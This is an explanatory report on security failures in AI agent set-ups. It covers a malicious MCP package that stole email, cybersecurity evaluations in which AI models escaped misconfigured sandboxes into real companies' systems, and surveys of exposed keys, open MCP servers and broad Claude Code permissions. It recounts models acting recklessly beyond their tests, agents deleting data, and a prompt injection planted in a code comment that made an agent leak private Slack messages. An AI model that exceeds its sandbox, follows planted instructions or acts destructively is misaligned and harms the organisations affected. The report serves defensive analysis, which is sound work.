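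The postmark-mcp package was clean for about two days before a malicious version appeared. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded it to npm on 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September. Fifteen versions in two days are not enough to establish reliability, and the dates don't support Koi's account of a betrayal of trust built up over months.

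The package was clean for its first two days, so inspecting the code would have revealed nothing to people who installed it then. They received the malicious line later, through an update. Anyone who installed the package afterwards received the line straight away, and comparing the code with Postmark's own could have exposed it.

Checking the publisher could have raised a doubt even on the first day. The package was named after a company's product, but an individual had uploaded it that same week. That would not have proved anything, since many honest developers publish packages for services they don't own. A host that warned about every such package would mostly interrupt people for no reason.

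Koi's automated monitoring flagged the change in the package's behaviour, and its researchers then read the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the malicious version appeared. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed kept forwarding email until they removed them. The public vulnerability database OSV listed the package on 26 September in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which allows other scanners to recognise it.

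Koi sells this kind of monitoring, and one success doesn't show how many malicious packages the monitoring misses. Koi's estimate of the damage is also mostly guesswork. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gives 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives Koi's figure of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. The Hacker News counted 1,643 downloads in total. Some of those must have been of clean versions, and others may have come from automated systems that nobody used for email.

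Pinning a package means naming an exact version in the configuration so that it doesn't update automatically. Pinning would have protected people who installed in the first two days, but it would have kept everyone who installed later on a malicious version. A rule against installing any release less than two weeks old would have protected both groups, because Koi exposed the theft within that time. But that rule would also delay urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody else inspects new releases during the wait.

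### Laboratory tests with an open internet connection

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack. In one common exercise, the tester hides a piece of information in a simulated network and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Several of the largest developers used tests built by Irregular, a contractor.

The fault was a mismatch between two parts of the set-up that different companies controlled, so somebody had to compare them to find it. Anthropic's prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment did have it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the companies and states that neither was aware of it. Each part could look correct on its own. The prompt was ordinary because tests of this kind usually run offline.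 An open connection would not have stood out either, because some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, as Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the real systems of three organisations, beginning in April. It later had to move that date back. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. The contractor and the kind of misconfiguration were the same. Meta and Google had cases as well:

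| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth to be disclosed | January 2026 | August or early September | 9 September |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google, three companies entered | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Meta, one company entered | No published date | Late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August |

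The misconfiguration therefore recurred for about six months before anyone noticed. It may have gone on longer, because a test in which the model never used the connection would have left no incident to find.

No routine check revealed the problem, although the oldest evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for about six months. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The search started on 23 July and had found the first three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

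That first search relied on an AI agent to go through 141,006 test runs and missed a set of transcripts that included the January case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million went to a second stage of review, and reported no further incidents of similar severity.

Irregular gives several reasons the fault was hard to notice. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring software flags the legitimate ones too. Irregular also says it typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

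The numbers bear this out for anyone reading transcripts. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched. If a reviewer had read 1,000 of those runs at random, the chance of coming across at least one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%.

Testing the connection is much more efficient, because it doesn't depend on the model doing anything unusual. If a machine could reach the internet whenever it started, trying to load an outside page would have exposed the problem on the first run. Anthropic says a careful check of every internet path before testing is one of the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner. This check has to cover every machine in the environment, but it doesn't require expertise in how models behave.

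Irregular's other error involved the name of a company it had invented as the target of one test. The name matched a real but little-known domain, which Irregular's background check had missed. Irregular says the issue originated in a single test scenario. But according to Anthropic, its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one involved the matching name, so a better name search would not have prevented the other two. Irregular now plans to recheck each environment before every run, partly because someone could register a previously unused domain between runs.

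The developers shared a contractor, Irregular, so one kind of mistake affected all of them. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as developers whose models had compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Google became the fourth when it confirmed its own case, and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed all the breaches had the same origin. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that it too could have checked the connections and read the logs more thoroughly.

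OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the disclosure that started these reviews, was a different kind of failure. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the agent in that attack reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. A check for known configuration errors would probably have found no problem with that environment.

The open connection was not the whole cause of Anthropic's incidents either. In July the company said they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had reasoned that everything they reached was part of a simulation. It withdrew that account in September. After experiments that changed the evidence the models saw, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that they had acted recklessly. It still believes that the incidents would not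 have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. A working check on the connection would therefore have prevented them, even if nobody had predicted how the models would reason.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It has since added monitoring and set requirements for contractors before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating under an initial eight-week agreement. Irregular disabled the affected test and intends to document each test's assumptions with the customer. This last step most directly addresses the original error, because the same people would see both the prompt and the network settings.

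### Which measure would probably have helped?

The entries in this table are judgements about what would have happened, which nobody can test by rerunning the events. Each entry assumes that someone would have read the warning or acted on the audit. A narrower default is a setting that limits access or delays damage unless somebody deliberately changes it. The table includes the Hugging Face attack for comparison.

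| Case | Setup warning | Repeated audit | Narrower default |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Perhaps, if Railway had shown that the token could delete data | Probably, if it had matched stored tokens with their scopes | Very probably: a delay on all deletions, or a token for domains only |
| Vercel and Context.ai | Probably not, since the employee had already accepted "Allow All" | Probably, through a review of connected applications | Probably: an administrator's approval for broad grants |
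| postmark-mcp | Perhaps, if it had shown the package's publisher and age | Only by ending the theft sooner | Probably: a waiting period for new releases |
| Misconfigured laboratory tests | Probably not, since both companies thought they knew the settings | Very probably, through a connection test before each run | Very probably: no outgoing traffic unless a test requires it |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | Probably not | Probably not |

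The narrower defaults come out best, but hindsight makes them look better than they are. After an incident, it is easy to think of the one setting that would have stopped it. A company has to choose its defaults beforehand, from hundreds of possible ones, and each gets in the way of some legitimate work. Railway's delay and a block on outgoing traffic are the most convincing entries because a company could choose them without knowing about the particular accident. Railway's dashboard already had the delay, and Anthropic had intended its tests to run offline.

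The cases are also a small, selected sample. PocketOS became famous because its founder wrote a dramatic post that got more than 6.8 million views within a week. The postmark-mcp theft became known through a company that sells protection against such thefts. Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper had reported it. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki, and OpenAI did not disclose the incident until the news agency reported it.

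Selection bias distorts the column on warnings most. If a developer reads a warning on a token page and picks a narrower scope, no incident follows and nobody writes about it. Published incidents include cases where a warning failed or never appeared but leave out those where one worked, so they can't show how often warnings succeed.

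## How common are unsafe set-ups, and why do their owners not notice?

Counting published incidents misses every dangerous set-up that hasn't failed yet, so security companies and academic researchers have looked for such set-ups directly, in public code, on the open internet and in the usage data of a coding agent. They found many weaknesses. However, most of the companies sell a remedy, and none of the surveys measured how often a weakness led to harm.

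### Keys in configuration files

In September 2026 Hush Security, which sells protection for the credentials that software uses, published a study of about 82,000 configuration files. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*, researchers searched public GitHub repositories for the filenames that major coding agents use, then examined every slot where a credential could go, such as the `BRAVE_API_KEY` line in the earlier example. In 12% of slots they found a hardcoded credential, meaning the key itself rather than a reference to a key stored somewhere safer.

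Developers often make these configuration files public so that other people working on the project get the same tools. This also publishes the key, which anyone on the internet can then copy.

Of the hardcoded credentials, 24% were types with broad scope that never expire by design, or about 3% of all slots (0.12 × 0.24). Hush also reports that 53% of the credentials whose scope it could classify gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Its researchers judged scope by credential type and did not log in with any of the keys, so they don't know how many still worked, and some owners had probably revoked theirs.

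It isn't always obvious that a string is a key. Some services issue keys in a recognisable format, but 55% of the hardcoded secrets had none. For these, Hush relied on the name of the slot, the length of the value, its pattern of characters and its Shannon entropy, a measure of randomness. If character *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of a string, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

A string of eight identical characters scores 0 and a string of eight different ones scores 3. Long random keys score higher than most ordinary text, but a weak database password may not, and a random-looking project identifier may score as high as a key. Hush says such identifiers made up a negligible share of its count, but more than half of the count still depends on this kind of judgement.

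Hush calls its figures lower bounds because GitHub's search covers only part of the site. The total number of exposed keys must be higher than the number found, but the 12% could be too high or too low, because hardcoded keys could be more or less common in the files the search missed.

People also keep keys in files they never publish. Token Security's *How to stop exposing secrets on your MCP configs* reports that 20% of computers with Claude Code or Cursor installed have hardcoded secrets in MCP configuration files. Token Security sells tools for finding such secrets, and the figure comes from its own customers, who may differ from other companies. A key on a private computer is much less exposed than one on GitHub, though the user's other programs can normally read it.

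Many of these users were following instructions from the makers of MCP servers. In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) describes how his employer, Astrix Security, collected the README files (introductory documentation) of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them. About 88% of servers required a credential. For 53% it was a static key or personal access token, which usually lasts until someone revokes it, and for 8.5% it was OAuth.

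The language model could not identify the type of credential for another 26.4% of servers, so the true share using static keys could be anywhere from 53% to about 79%. Skverer also reports that about 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real server, which would leave a sample of roughly 3,600. Those came mostly from the more popular projects, because the search ranked results by popularity.

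A static key isn't necessarily dangerous, since it could be read-only and limited to a single table, and documentation seldom shows which key a user will choose. The study therefore supports a narrower claim, that most server makers have settled on a kind of credential that stays valid if someone steals it. Alongside the study, Astrix released a free tool that fetches keys from a secure store when a server starts. Skverer acknowledges that the tool doesn't reduce the keys' permissions or lifetimes, and Astrix sells a product that does.

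### Servers that answer strangers

Anyone who finds the address of a remote MCP server without authentication can list its tools and probably use them. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that the security company Knostic searched for such servers using Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and found 1,862 servers. The team checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without requiring authentication.

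This result can't show what share of all MCP servers are open, because Knostic mapped servers that responded to a handshake from a stranger and so probably missed those that demanded a login first. The team asked each server in the sample for its list of tools but didn't run any of them, to avoid affecting other people's systems. The result confirms that most of the 1,862 servers are what Knostic took them for.

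*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.55% of 7,973 live servers offered their tools with no authentication. The team, university researchers in China, gathered 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines and identified the live servers, including those that require a login, by sending each address an MCP handshake. Two researchers checked a random 100 of the 7,973 and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

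The team then looked at a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold anything sensitive. One was a company's internal customer database, accidentally put on the internet without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, telephone numbers and home or business addresses. The paper does not give the sample size, so readers cannot estimate how many of the other open servers are like this one.

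Requiring a login does not guarantee that a server is safe either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth (the match with Knostic's 119 is a coincidence) and found at least one flaw in each. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved the feature that lets new applications register themselves automatically. Many of the flaws could let a stranger take over a user's account. The sample probably makes OAuth servers look worse than they are, because the team had to exclude 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls.

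Counts of servers vary enormously with the method:

| Source | Date | Servers | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Undated | 1,862 | Shodan, then handshakes without a login |
| Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | The company's own scan of the internet |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 | Two search engines, then handshakes |
| *Exposed by Design* (2026) | July 2026 | About 640 | Eleven public sources, then confirmation that each was active |

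Censys, which sells data from its internet scans, had found more than 21,000 MCP servers by 6 May. It began looking for MCP only on 24 April, so much of that increase must come from the scanner finding servers that already existed. *Exposed by Design* treats its own count of 640 as a conservative lower bound for the same reason, and none of these counts can be used to measure a trend.

The tools on the open servers are more worrying than the number of servers. Censys found 1,056 servers with tools for querying databases and 687 with tools for controlling a computer. About 90 of those 687 had tools with names like `run_command`. One server appeared to run on somebody's personal laptop and gave access to its command line and clipboard. But Censys classified servers by the names of their tools and never ran any of the tools. One server, labelled as a company's production server and listing what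 looked like API keys, was judged most likely to be a decoy to attract attackers. Over 40% of the open servers had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other, which suggests that many people had started a ready-made example and left it running.

### Standing permissions in Claude Code

A company's own figures avoid some of these problems, because it can see what its users have set. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that allows some shell commands in advance. A shell is the program that runs typed commands, and through it an agent can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether, and 62% of users had at some time used that bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

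A rule that lets an agent run a project's tests without asking saves time and risks little. Broad rules are the concern. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. Allowing an interpreter is nearly the same as allowing any shell command, because the agent can write a Python program that does anything a shell command could.

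If the percentages are shares of all users, 48% of users had a very broad rule and only 1.5% had written only narrow ones. If they are shares of the users who wrote rules, about 24% of all users had a very broad rule (0.48 × 0.495), and about as many had written only narrower ones.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, offers a rough check. It collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files from public GitHub repositories and reported in January that 14.5% let the agent run any Python program, 14.4% any program in Node (which runs JavaScript) and 2.6% a shell directly. Together, these rules appear in at most 31.5% of the files. That is closer to the second reading of Anthropic's figures, which implies that 48% of rule-writers had a rule this broad, than to the first, which implies 97%. But UpGuard counted projects rather than people, its data are at least five months older, and Anthropic may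 have counted more interpreters, so it is safer to say that between a quarter and a half of users had given the agent nearly free use of the machine.

Some users probably didn't realise how much they had allowed. UpGuard explains that after a user has approved similar commands several times, Claude Code offers to add a rule, which may allow a command with any arguments. The second most common permission in the files, in 29% of them, was for `find`, a command for locating files. Someone who allows it would reasonably expect the agent to search for things, but `find` can also run any other program on each file it locates. A further 22.2% allowed `rm`, which deletes files permanently.

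Developers normally keep these permission files out of public repositories, so UpGuard's sample consists of people who didn't, and they may be less careful in other ways too. Also, a broad rule or a bypassed check doesn't make a session dangerous if the session runs in a sandbox that holds nothing valuable. Neither company separates those sessions from the rest.

Anthropic published its figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with the automated check described earlier. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have used that check by default, which suspends the broadest rules while it is on. The June figures describe behaviour before the change, when the share of people with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

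### Why exposure is not harm

An exposed key causes a loss only if it still works, gives access to something that matters, and is found by someone willing to use it, and an open server causes a loss only if it gives access to real data. The surveys don't check these conditions, partly for ethical reasons, since testing a stranger's key means logging in to that person's account.

Counts of suspected vulnerabilities can shrink a lot when checked. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent searched the code of 19,000 MCP projects and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass with the same model removed about 2,500 as obvious mistakes. A different model then checked a random 2,287 of the rest and accepted only 438 (19%), which people still had to review by hand.

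The closest thing to a measured rate of harm comes from Anthropic, which used a model to grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share among all sessions is presumably far smaller, because the system flags sessions that look suspicious. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions its system flagged, so readers can't work out the overall rate.

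The proportion of agents that have all three parts of the lethal trifecta is also unknown, and this second gap matters more for deciding whom to warn. These surveys counted single weaknesses, such as a key in a file, a server without a login or a broad rule, but the danger in the Sentry case came from a combination of connections that might each have passed a survey. A company that studied public configuration files could look for such combinations, because each file lists an agent's servers together.

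### Why the owner sees no sign of trouble

People notice ordinary software faults because something stops working, but an agent with too much access, such as an administrator's key, keeps working. Its owner gets an error message for nearly every missing permission, and has to interrupt other work to find out why, but gets none for an unnecessary one. Over time, owners tend to fix the errors by adding access.

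Harm is also too rare to correct this impression. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that a developer's set-up has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm in any week, that the weeks are independent, and that the developer always notices harm when it happens. The chance of a whole year without any signal is

0.999⁵² ≈ 0.949,

or about 95%. The developer would have to wait more than 13 years for an even chance of a single incident.

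A quiet year should hardly change the developer's mind, either. Suppose she began by thinking it equally likely that the set-up carried this risk and that it carried none. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it carries none is now

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.949) ≈ 0.513.

She has reason to raise her confidence only from 50% to 51%. Most people would feel far more reassured after 52 weeks in which the agent did everything they asked.

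At the same risk, about ten in every 10,000 developers with this set-up would come to harm each week. A company that employed 100 of them would have a better than 99% chance of at least one incident in a year. If customers reported incidents, the maker of a popular host application or an issuer of keys could therefore discover the danger within weeks, while a single customer would probably not discover it in a decade. This calculation optimistically assumes that the risk is constant. Once an attacker discovers a method that works on a common set-up, many of its users may come to harm in the same week, after years in which none did.

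People also don't always notice harm. A deletion is easy to notice, as when PocketOS's customers' bookings vanished, but stealing data by copying it leaves the original in place. The people whose email the postmark-mcp package copied still saw their messages arrive normally. If the developer in the example noticed only half of all harmful events, her chance of a year without a signal would rise to about 97%.

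Someone who discovers a loss may still not trace it to a setting. The thief uses a valid key, so the service records the request as authorised. The key may have come from any of several files, and the person who created it may have left the company. Hush's chief executive, Micha Rave, says the riskiest keys his company found had "no owner and no expiry".

Owners can also believe they have fixed a problem when they haven't. Git, the system that GitHub is built on, keeps every earlier version of a file, so a key deleted from the current version remains available in the old ones. Hush looked back through up to seven revisions of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials and found 243, about 3%, where this had happened. To end the exposure, the owner has to replace the key at the service that issued it, but nothing in the cleaned-up file would indicate that.

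### Who can see what

Other companies might notice a danger that the owner misses, since most connections involve several companies and each has some of the information needed to recognise it. Zhou and colleagues point out that different organisations often build and run the host's client, the MCP server and the service that grants authorisation.

| Party | That an agent uses the credential | What the credential permits | Which other tools the agent has |
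|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer of the credential | Usually hidden for a pasted key | Visible | Hidden |
| Publisher of a local server | Hidden once the user has downloaded it | Hidden, since the user supplies the key | Hidden |
| Operator of a remote server | Usually visible | Visible for access it grants or requests itself | Hidden |
| Maker of the host application | Visible in the application | Often hidden for a pasted key, partly visible with OAuth | Visible for tools the user added there |
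| Owner | Visible, if they remember | Available from the issuer | Visible, if they check every application |

When a developer pastes a GitHub token that can delete repositories into a configuration file, GitHub knows what the token permits but may be unable to tell whether an agent or an old script is using it. The server's publisher wrote the code that uses the token but, if the server runs locally, may never learn that this developer exists. The host application starts the server and passes it the token. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes this arrangement in the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database, which take long-lived keys from settings that the host manages. The application can read the key, but the key's characters don't show what it permits.

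OAuth gives the host more information about the access being granted, because the application itself requests the scopes, but it doesn't always cover every step. In 81 of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, the MCP server was also a client of another service and held a second authorisation there. That second authorisation determines what can be done with the user's files or messages, and its scopes may be much wider than the ones visible to the host.

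The host's list of tools is the only one that covers more than one company's tools, but it leaves out any key that happens to be in a file the agent can open. An agent used such a key to destroy PocketOS's database. Railway, which had issued it, knew what the key could do but had no reason to know that an agent would find it.

A company could see the whole set-up only if others shared information that they now keep separate. A key's issuer, for example, could let the host look up what the key permits when a user pastes it in. But every issuer would then learn which AI products its customers use, and a thief could use the same lookup to find out what a stolen key permits. For now, only the owner can gather all this information, which requires visiting several websites and opening several files.

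### Normalisation of deviance

Some security researchers think that, besides lacking information, people are learning to accept risks they once knew to avoid. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for what happens when an organisation relaxes a safety rule, suffers no harm, and comes to treat the relaxed practice as normal. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after damage to the seals on earlier flights had come to seem acceptable.

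*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies the idea to AI. Rehberger points out that language models do not reliably follow instructions, least of all when an attacker can influence what they read, yet companies let the models' output trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so the companies become less careful or drop human oversight, and "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". That is a mistake, because the invented developer above had a year without incident, and it justified only about one percentage point more confidence.

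If Rehberger is right, we would expect people to check less as they gain trouble-free experience, and an Anthropic study from February 2026 provides some evidence that they do. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, new Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for users with at least 750 previous sessions. The longest stretches of unsupervised work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened smoothly and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits had changed more than the technology. The study, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints, refers to "a steady accumulation of trust".

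It also gives a less troubling explanation. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the difference may come from people adjusting a new product to suit them. People who found the agent unreliable also probably stopped before reaching 750 sessions, which weakens the comparison by experience.

The experienced users were still paying attention, which is harder to reconcile with Rehberger's argument. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupted the agent more often than new users did, especially when something seemed unusual. Instead of approving actions in advance, they supervised the agent as it worked. This is sensible for most programming, because the developer can undo a bad edit, but much less so for actions that nobody can undo. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds,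 and a file is stolen as soon as the agent sends it.

Anthropic concluded in its study that people give models less freedom than the models could handle, which is nearly the opposite of Rehberger's judgement. The two judgements are partly about different things, because a model can do hours of competent work and still follow a stranger's instruction in the middle of it. Growing trust would be justified if it grew no faster than models' resistance to attack. The latest models do resist much better, but the users in the study were already trusting models more before those models existed.

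The argument fits stored keys less well, because normalisation of deviance needs a rule that people once followed. Skverer recalls that when Anthropic released the protocol, almost all the sample servers used the simplest and broadest credentials available, such as a personal access token for GitHub or a plain username and password for Postgres. The official examples were later improved, but by then thousands of developers had copied the original pattern. Someone who followed one of these servers' instructions was not breaking any rule they had been taught. Only 1.1% of UpGuard's files contained even one rule forbidding the agent to do something, so most of their owners had probably never set a limit that they could later relax.

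The misconfigured laboratory tests do not fit either, because both companies believed that the tests were offline and nobody had decided to tolerate anything.

The remedy should depend on how the set-up became unsafe. If people drifted into unsafe habits, as many users of permission prompts seem to have, a product could make broad permissions expire and ask again after a month, although someone who has clicked "don't ask again" may well click it a second time. If people copied an unsafe example, a reminder of good practice comes too late, and correcting the example helps only those who haven't copied it yet. The keys of people who already copied it keep working until somebody replaces them.

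## What do current products tell people when they make a connection?

Several products for running agents carry warnings, some of them blunt, although an agent itself gives its owner no sign that its access is dangerous. OpenAI labels certain features "Elevated Risk", and Anthropic named one of Claude Code's options `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. But most of these warnings concern a single feature, folder or server, and many don't reappear once the user has accepted them.

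### Labels on risky features

In February 2026 OpenAI began putting an "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of features in ChatGPT, its browser ChatGPT Atlas and its coding agent Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), some features that use the network carry risks that the industry can't yet fully control, and users should be able to decide whether to accept those risks.

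OpenAI's example is the Codex screen where a developer can give the agent internet access, for instance to look up documentation. The screen shows the label and explains what the setting changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. It also lets the developer restrict the agent to chosen web domains and certain types of request. The warning is well placed because the developer sees it while making the decision, next to the safer options. Railway's token page also had a safer option, but it was hard to recognise.

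OpenAI attaches its Elevated Risk label to a feature, regardless of what else the user has connected. A developer whose project folder holds the keys to a live database sees the same label as one working on a toy project. The label is also mainly about attackers. OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* lists prompt injection as the most common risk behind it, so a reader would learn little about an agent that deletes something by mistake.

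The label also has a legal effect, because OpenAI's standard warranties don't cover features that carry it. OpenAI tells users to turn these features on only if they understand and accept the extra risk.

OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it judges that better safeguards have made the risk acceptable for general use. This is reasonable because a label that stays on everything soon stops being informative. But removing it also takes the warning away from anyone who has given the agent an administrator's key, and the feature may still be too risky for them.

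### Switching features off instead

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode on the same day as the labels. It disables or limits features that an attacker could use to get data out, including live web access, images in responses, agent mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. Browsing still works, but only with copies of pages that OpenAI has stored, so no live request leaves the company's network. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even if an attacker tricks the model.

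The mode mainly removes the third part of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out, which is why it blocks even images. Strangers' instructions can still reach the model, because a stored copy of a web page can contain the same malicious text as the original. Those instructions could distort an answer.

At first only organisations could use the mode, through ChatGPT's plans for enterprises, education, healthcare and teachers. OpenAI said it was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and that most people didn't need it. On 4 June 2026 the company announced it was extending the mode to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. Personal users can find it in their security settings.

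Workplace administrators can exempt specific apps, and specific actions within them, since some jobs would be impossible otherwise. But an exemption that lets ChatGPT post where outsiders can read would reopen a route for data to leak. The bigger limitation is that somebody has to turn the mode on, and a person who has never heard of prompt injection has little reason to look for it.

### Trusting a project or a server

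A software project copied from the internet can include its own MCP configuration, and the programs it lists will run on the user's machine. Makers of coding tools therefore warn people about configurations someone else wrote.

Claude Code shows a trust dialog when someone starts an interactive session in an unfamiliar folder, and normally saves the answer for that folder, according to Anthropic's security documentation. It shows a separate approval prompt for the servers in the project's `.mcp.json`, a file that teams use to share connections. Until the user trusts the folder, Claude Code ignores any setting in a downloaded project that would approve the project's own servers.

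According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads a project's servers without showing the approval prompt in runs started by a script, in programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK (a kit for making agents), and in many cloud sessions. Often nobody is watching these sessions, so nobody would be there to answer a prompt.

People get less warning about servers they add themselves. The command `claude mcp add` confirms that it has saved the entry but doesn't check the credential. Claude Code's "configuration warnings" cover stray spaces in a value, conflicting uses of one name, reserved names and missing environment variables, all of which can stop a connection from working properly. None of the listed warnings concerns what the credential permits. With OAuth, if a tool call fails because the token lacks a scope, the error message names the missing scope. As in the previous section, owners are told when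 a credential grants too little access but not when it grants too much.

Anthropic gives better advice in its documentation. It tells users to verify that they trust each server, warns that servers which fetch outside content can expose them to prompt injection, and recommends a read-only account for a database. Its GitHub example uses a token restricted to the repositories the agent needs. Anthropic also reviews servers before listing them in its directory, but says it does not audit the security of any MCP server. A user who copies a command from a server's README may never see this advice.

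Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, also has separate trust decisions for projects and servers, but servers configured inside a project inherit its trust, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. VS Code can require a separate decision for a server from another source, such as the user's own profile, and can prompt the user again when that server's configuration changes. Few of the other messages reappear after a change like this.

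Inherited trust makes changes to a shared project easy to miss. If a developer trusts a project in March and a colleague adds a server to its configuration in June, the new server can start without its own prompt. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* tells developers to check a project's server commands, including changes made by others, before trusting the project, so the developer has to notice the addition.

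VS Code used to require users to confirm that they trusted a server whenever they added it to a project or changed its configuration, according to an earlier version of Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code*. The dialog linked to the configuration so that users could read it, but it did not appear if they started the server directly from the configuration file.

VS Code also has a sandbox for local servers on macOS and Linux. When a user turns it on, the editor approves the server's tool calls automatically. Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* explains that this is because the server "runs in a controlled environment". That reasoning is sound for files on the user's machine but weak for outside services. The sandbox can limit a server to one company's web address, but it can't change what the server's key permits there. If the key allows deleting customer records, the server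 could delete them without asking the user first. Microsoft cautions that its agent sandbox does not protect credentials that users deliberately put inside it.

In 2025, Windsurf, another code editor with an agent, ran all of an MCP server's tools without asking, and no setting would make it ask. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who applied normalisation of deviance to AI, found this after adding a server. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration* describes how he planted an instruction in a source code comment, which led the agent to copy a message from a private Slack channel to a public one. He recommended that an editor show a new server's tools when the user adds it, and let the user choose which run automatically, which need approval and which stay off.

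Rehberger reported the problem on 30 May 2025. By the time he published, Windsurf let users disable individual tools, and its chief executive later told him the company was working on fixes. His article doesn't record whether the company released them, so what it describes about Windsurf in 2025 is not reliable evidence of how the product works now.

### Turning the checks off

Developers can disable nearly all of Claude Code's permission checks with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, whose name includes a warning. The first interactive session in this mode opens with a dialog in which the user must accept responsibility for unchecked actions, and the program closes if the user declines. Anthropic warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its launch post for the alternative, that skipping permissions can have "dangerous and destructive outcomes" and should happen only in isolated environments.

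The dialog is clear, but Claude Code saves the user's acceptance and skips the dialog in later sessions. Someone who accepts it for a harmless experiment won't normally see it again when using bypass mode in an environment with production keys. The user can also make the mode a default and stop typing the flag. The main reminder is then a status bar line showing that the bypass is on.

Even in this mode, Claude Code asks before running a few extreme commands, such as one that deletes the user's home folder. Anthropic has since added a variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that removes those prompts too. Anthropic says that Claude Code normally prints a notice at every startup when the variable is set. This is more useful than a dialog that appears once, because it also reaches users who set the option months ago or whose colleague set it.

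### Pre-approvals broad enough to run any code

Auto mode addresses the broad permission rules described in the previous section. Claude Code applies the user's rules before it runs the mode's automated check, so a rule that allowed every Python command would let any Python program skip the check.

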